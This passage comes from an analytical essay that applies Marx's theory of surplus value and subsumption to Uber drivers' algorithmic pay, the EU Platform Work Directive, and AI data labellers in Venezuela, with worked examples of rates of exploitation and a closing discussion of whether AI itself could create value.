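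Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, as the company says, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. The average is misleading because Uber takes a larger share of expensive rides. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. The amount Uber kept for each hour drivers spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020 to early 2022 to £11.70 in 2023–24. Binns and colleagues call this a surplus, but it is not surplus value in Marx's sense, because Uber has to pay staff and other costs out of it, and part of the drivers' pay covers fuel and cars, which Marx would count as constant capital. The hourly figures also appear not to be adjusted for inflation. Prices rose by more than a quarter between the two periods by the retail price index, which the study uses elsewhere, so much of the increase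 may be inflation.

The researchers also conclude that drivers' old knowledge of what a trip would pay stopped being useful. A statistical model they trained on trips from 2022 failed completely to predict pay for trips from 2023. However, a model trained on 2019 data predicted pay in 2024 well, with a score of 0.83 out of 1. Uber changed how it recorded fares in 2022, so that year's records may partly explain the first model's failure.

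The study best supports the hybrid reading. Uber gained more power over prices without changing how anyone drives, and drivers lost money mainly by waiting. If the software had brought about full real subsumption, drivers should have carried passengers for more of their day, but they did so for less of it. The longer waits also fit poorly with Joyce's view, because he follows Marx in expecting formal subsumption to make work more continuous. Still, Uber could not price every trip separately without software, so more than ownership has changed in the trade. The evidence is limited because the drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and those with grievances may have been keener to join. Demand and the number of drivers also changed over the period, so the study cannot show that the new pricing caused the fall in pay.

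### Ways round the app

Drivers question and sometimes resist the software's decisions. Before Uber banned the question, one driver asked a passenger about the fare and learned that she had paid £64 for a ride that earned the driver £32. Others compare notes on the dispatch system in online forums or turn down bad trips. However, refusing trips does not obviously raise earnings. In the UK sample, drivers whose hourly pay held up had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, and when many drivers are waiting, another soon takes a refused trip. Collective methods have achieved more. Drivers pooled the records that made the Uber study possible, and court cases won drivers worker status in the UK and couriers employee status in Spain.

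Such tactics can also help the company. Michael Burawoy, whom Qin and Cheon's survey also covers, found that machine-shop workers enjoyed trying to beat their piece-rate quotas as a game, and that by playing it they went along with the system that exploited them. Similarly, a driver who has learned to catch the best trips is still working for Uber. We cannot tell from resistance alone which kind of subsumption this is, since assembly-line workers resist too. But a driver can turn down a job or log off mid-afternoon, while a Foxconn assembler who regularly let phones go past would soon lose the job.

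The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bases employment status on how people actually work, including any automated management, rather than on what their contract calls them. If the facts indicate direction and control, the law must presume that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. A driver can therefore count as an employee even if nobody has redesigned driving. Every earlier draft included an EU-wide presumption, but Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025) explains that the final text leaves each country to create its own. Platforms must also tell workers, including the self-employed, the main factors their automated systems use, explain decisions on request and have a human decide on suspensions. Member states had until 2 December 2026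 to put the directive into national law. Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) records that Germany had not published a draft by late September. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to use the change to weaken existing labour laws.

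## Who produces surplus value when an AI system is trained?

People who label images for AI companies have less say over their work than ride-app drivers, who still decide how to steer and brake. The client specifies nearly every step of the labelling. Image labelling is one kind of data work, in which people are paid to collect, label, check or rank data for AI systems.

The closest example in Fuchs's book is on the second page. Fuchs searched Amazon Mechanical Turk for speech transcription jobs on 20 November 2012 and found three. Assuming six hours of typing for each hour of recording, he calculated that two of them paid $4 an hour and the third $3, while professional transcription services charged $15 to $25. Three jobs on one day are a small sample, and he is comparing a worker's earnings with a firm's price, which also has to cover overheads. But even if only half the price reached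 the typist, she would earn roughly two to four times as much as the Mechanical Turk worker.

Fuchs has written little about AI since. His chapter *Robots and Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Digital Capitalism* (2022) is mainly about ideology and humanism. None of the article titles from 2017 to early 2026 listed on his website, *Critical Studies of Communication, Digital Media & Society*, mentions AI. Others extended the digital labour debate to AI. Fuchs's chapter in *The Handbook of Digital Labor* (2025) is about digital capitalism. According to the contents list at the bookseller Schweitzer Online, Antonio Casilli, Paola Tubaro and colleagues wrote the handbook's chapter on AI data work. In a post about his book *Waiting for Robots*, Casilli (2025) argues that AI will continue to need human labour.

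### Whose labour goes into a model?

| Group | Pay | What they make | Who sells the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers on platforms | Usually by the task | Labels, ratings, recordings | The platform, to an AI developer |
| Data workers at outsourcing firms | Often a wage | Much the same | The firm, to an AI developer |
| Engineers | Salary, often with shares | Software and the model itself | The developer, as access to the model |
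| Authors and people who post online | Nothing from the developer, unless it buys a licence | Books, articles, posts | The developer sells access to a model trained on them |
| Chatbot users | Nothing, and some pay a subscription | Prompts, corrections, ratings | The developer, if it trains later models on them |

The engineers are the easiest case because they earn a salary and build something their employer sells. On Marx's narrower definition, they can therefore produce surplus value however well they are paid. Fuchs calls Google's engineers a "labour aristocracy", an old Marxist term for workers whose high pay sets them apart from the rest of their class. Engineers who own shares in the company also receive part of the surplus.

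### From instructions to payment

Yale sociologist Julian Posada chose to study Venezuela after a colleague noticed how much of the web traffic to data-work platforms came from there, he says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*. For the book excerpted in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) interviewed 38 data workers, mostly in Venezuela, and analysed web traffic and the instructions workers receive. He did the fieldwork during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released, so it is a better guide to how the work is organised than to what it pays now.

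Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), an earlier paper based on overlapping fieldwork, describes the tasks in detail. For example, a client that needs a labelled street scene to train a self-driving car first writes instructions listing the permitted labels, often dozens, with separate ones for police cars and ambulances. One client gave instructions for pedestrians sitting on the ground or on benches and later had to add a label for people lying there.

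On one platform, new workers take a week-long unpaid course called a boot camp. A worker named Cecilia recalled being told there to think like a machine, not like a human. In her work, she outlines each object on the screen and picks its label from a menu that she usually can't add to. A scene takes about an hour. Before starting, she has to check the scan for a fault that makes stationary objects appear to move. If she misses it and labels the scene, she isn't paid.

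The labels are then checked. A label counts as accurate if it matches what the client had in mind, and workers whose labels don't match can lose their pay or their account. Software bugs sometimes cause correct work to be marked wrong, and workers warn each other about these bugs on Facebook and WhatsApp. Cecilia can withdraw her earnings only when they reach a minimum, which ranged from $5 to $12 across the platforms. If the platform bans her before then, she loses the money. Miceli and Posada's interviewees made $15 to $60 a week, averaging around $20.

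Posada's book opens with a family of four. The 13-year-old son started first and earned 18 cents on an old computer the government had given to schoolchildren. Soon the children were labelling roads, while their mother María labelled supermarket products and their father Rogelio labelled items in warehouses. On their best day, in December 2020, the family made $20. Within months, the best-paid task had disappeared and one platform had ended its hourly pay. By summer 2021, their work on the other platform no longer earned them the $5 a week they needed to cash out.

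### A factory department at home

The case for real subsumption is stronger for data labelling than for Uber, because labelling software limits what a worker can do with each object on the screen. This resembles the split between planning and execution that Braverman described.

On the other hand, the arrangement looks more like the merchant with his independent cobblers than like a factory. The platform provides no workplace and often no computer. María's family learned from YouTube and divided the tasks among themselves. Many workers read little English, so they write each other guides in Spanish. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) observes that workers' online groups provide support and training that would normally be the employer's job.

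Working at home does not settle the matter, though. Marx described the home workers of his day, who sewed and made lace for large firms, as an outside department of the factory. Data workers also cannot always choose their hours, and many Venezuelans start very early to match office hours in the United States. Help from relatives and friends saves the platform money, while the client keeps control of the labels. The platform has less control over who does the work, and a 13-year-old was able to work without it noticing.

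Conventional employees can have more control over their work than people whom platforms treat as independent contractors. Miceli and Posada also studied an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires, which they call Alamo. In 2019 it paid data workers regular wages at the legal minimum, about $1.70 an hour. For one project, the client asked the workers to devise their own labels for vehicles, and they argued over which Spanish words would sound neutral outside Argentina.

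### The $10 batch

Imagine that an AI developer pays a platform $10 for a batch of labelled images. The platform pays the worker $3 and uses up $1 of equipment:

s = $10 − $1 − $3 = $6

The rate of exploitation is 6/3, or 200%. This assumes that price equals value, so that the $10 reflects the labour in the batch and the equipment used up. Without that assumption, we know only that the platform has a margin of $6. The calculation also leaves out the platform's own staff. If they contribute to the batch and their wages come to $2, then v is $5, s is $4 and the rate falls to 80%.

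Piece wages let the platform avoid paying workers for rejected work. Suppose the client rejects one batch in four and nobody pays for it. The platform collects $30 for the other three, pays the worker $9 and uses up $4 of equipment, so it keeps $17. If it had to pay the worker for all four batches, it would keep $14.

The surplus in this example goes to the platform, not the AI developer. For the developer, the $10 is constant capital, like leather in the boot workshop. The developer benefits from the worker's low pay only if the platform passes on some of the saving in a lower price. There may also be more than one company between the worker and the developer, and each can take a share of the $6. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes chains of contractors, brokers and suppliers, which it calls "deep labour" by analogy with the layers of a neural network.

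The wage may not cover the value of the worker's labour-power. Twenty dollars a week is about $87 a month. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) cites an average monthly wage in Venezuela of $138, which was too little for a household's basic food. Yet data work was the main income for three quarters of the Venezuelan workers studied. Unlike the bootmaker, many of these workers probably sell their labour-power below its value, and relatives make up the difference with other earnings or unpaid care. *From Machinery to Social Reproduction* (Hoang Minh, 2026) draws on Marxist feminists to argue that AI depends on such unpaid work as well as on hidden paid labour.

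### Posts, books and chats

Hoang Minh goes further and says that companies also capture care and everyday communication as data without recognising them as labour. Laurenz Sachenbacher disagrees. He is on the core team of the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own conditions. In *Reclaiming Scientific Inquiry as a Tool for Workers' Struggle*, he writes that the traces users leave online are not productive labour, because users have no wage relation with the company, and that data work alone makes the data usable for profit. His argument about users relies on the wage test that Fuchs rejects. His claim about data work is too strong, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text that nobody has labelled by hand.

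Kangal's idea that user activity is a raw material fits this text better. Marx wrote that Milton was an unproductive worker when he wrote *Paradise Lost*, while a hack who turns out books for a publisher is productive. A novelist may therefore have produced surplus value for her publisher long before an AI developer copies her book. The developer gets the book without paying for it, but has not set her to work. She may have an excellent claim to compensation without being a worker whom the developer exploits in Marx's sense.

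Chats are harder to classify. Posada gave a talk at the research institute Data & Society under the heading *We all do data work when we interact with AI*. "All" is too broad, since somebody who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe is not doing a data worker's job. But somebody who picks the better of two answers is doing almost exactly what workers on one of the Venezuelan platforms were paid to do when they compared two lists of search suggestions. If the company uses that choice in training, it saves a rater's fee, much as Facebook saved on translators. This is the strongest case for counting unpaid users as producers of value, though it covers only the few seconds they spend choosing and not every hour they spend online.

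### The model as dead labour

Marx called machines and materials "dead labour" because they embody work that people did in the past. Machines are fixed capital, the part of constant capital that lasts through many rounds of production and passes on its value gradually. A trained model fits this description. If training costs $100 million and the model answers ten billion questions before the company retires it, each answer carries one cent of that cost. Like a machine, the model can lose value early if a rival learns to build an equally good one for less.

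The labelled images are part of that $100 million. The platform has already made its $6 on each batch. The developer paid the full $10 per batch, so it can pass on only $10 in the price of its answers. It therefore does not collect surplus value from the same labeller every time someone uses the model. It could do so only if it had bought the labels for less than their value.

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli uses Marx to explain how people come to design such machines. In his lecture *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) traces what he calls the labour theory of automation to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computing pioneer. In this theory, employers first divide a job into simple steps, and people then design a machine based on that division. Gaspard de Prony had organised the hand calculation of logarithmic tables in this way, and Babbage set out to mechanise the method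 with his Difference Engine. Dividing a job also lets an employer pay for only as much skill as each step needs. Pasquinelli finds the same pattern in AI. Workers on Mechanical Turk helped make ImageNet, an early dataset for deep learning, by labelling pictures one at a time, and models learned to do the labelling.

The theory suits image recognition very well. It suits language models less well, because no manager divided up the writing of the novels and forum posts they learn from. Pasquinelli responds by treating all knowledge as a division of labour in a broad sense, but then almost any machine seems to fit. The theory also concerns the design of machines, so it cannot be used to determine who produces surplus value. In discussing value, Pasquinelli conflates the rate of profit and the rate of exploitation, which in the $10 batch are 150% and 200% respectively. He explains the AI business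 mainly as monopoly rent on collective knowledge.

### A small wage bill

The most serious difficulty with tracing AI profits to data workers is that their wages are so small compared with other spending on AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, a 2026 article in *tripleC*, private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025. Suppose that a million data workers each earned $20 a week. Their wages would total $1.04 billion a year, less than 0.4% of that investment. At a rate of exploitation of 200%, they would produce about $2.1 billion of surplus value, a return of 0.7%. For their labour alone to yield a 10% return, the rate would have to be about 2,750%. The number of workers is invented, and a year's investment is not the same as a year's costs, but the figures would have to be very wrong for labelling to account for the industry's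 profits.

Engineers and other staff might supply some of the rest. But Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI needs much constant capital and few workers, so s is small compared with c + v, and with almost complete automation the rate of profit approaches zero. This applies to a whole economy more than to one industry. In the third volume of *Capital*, competition spreads surplus value across industries in proportion to the capital invested, so an industry with few workers can earn a normal profit from what workers produce elsewhere. A company with few rivals may take even more, as rent. An AI developer's profits are therefore poor evidence of how much surplus value its own workers produced, let alone its suppliers' workers.

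Developers also use fewer human labels for some kinds of training, because one model can write practice problems, another can attempt them, and a program can run the code or check the proof. Pasquinelli takes "model collapse", the decline in quality when models train on AI-generated text, as evidence that automation always depends on living labour. However, the problem is most serious when nobody filters the text, and an automatic check can remove wrong answers before training. A poem or a conversation with a frightened patient is harder to check this way. Casilli may well be right that AI will always need people, but the number could fall, since one person who writes a good test can replace many labellers.

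Writing such tests often takes an expert. Hendrix reports Posada's argument that gig-style terms are now spreading even to doctors and lawyers. If a client pays $200 for an hour in which a doctor checks a model's answers, and the platform pays her $100 and uses up $1 of equipment, the surplus is $99 and the rate of exploitation is 99%, about half the labeller's. Yet the platform makes over 16 times as much from her hour as from his batch. Well-paid workers can therefore be exploited in Marx's sense, but their pay is evidence against the idea that AI depends only on poverty wages. Qualifications do not guarantee good pay. Some of the Venezuelans who label images for a few dollars are engineers and scientists with degrees, whose other options at home pay badly.

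### Could a machine create value?

Sachenbacher, like Marx, holds that only human labour produces surplus value. On this view, a developer with the best model can charge more until others catch up, just as the first workshop with new tools could, but the model itself adds no surplus value. Competition does not eliminate the surplus from labour-power in the same way, because wages depend on what workers need and can bargain for.

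In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff question whether this must always hold. They accept that today's AI is machinery, but argue that a future system with human-like general abilities might create value. The review *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* explains that they define AI as software's ability to make reasonable generalisations from limited data in a given time, so machines can have more or less of it. Marx distinguished the worst architect from the best bee by the architect's ability to plan a building before constructing it. If planning is the criterion, excluding a machine that can plan seems arbitrary.

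But ability alone would not put the machine in the bootmaker's position, because she owns her labour-power, has to sell it to live and can refuse a longer day. A company owns its model, so it pays for chips and electricity instead of a wage, and rivals can build similar models, which pushes the price of the output towards the cost of running them. To produce surplus value as Marx describes it, an AI system would need to sell its own labour-power and have a reason to accept the terms. Otherwise, a platform that replaces its $3 labeller with a model has just cut its costs, and it keeps the extra profit only until its competitors do the same.
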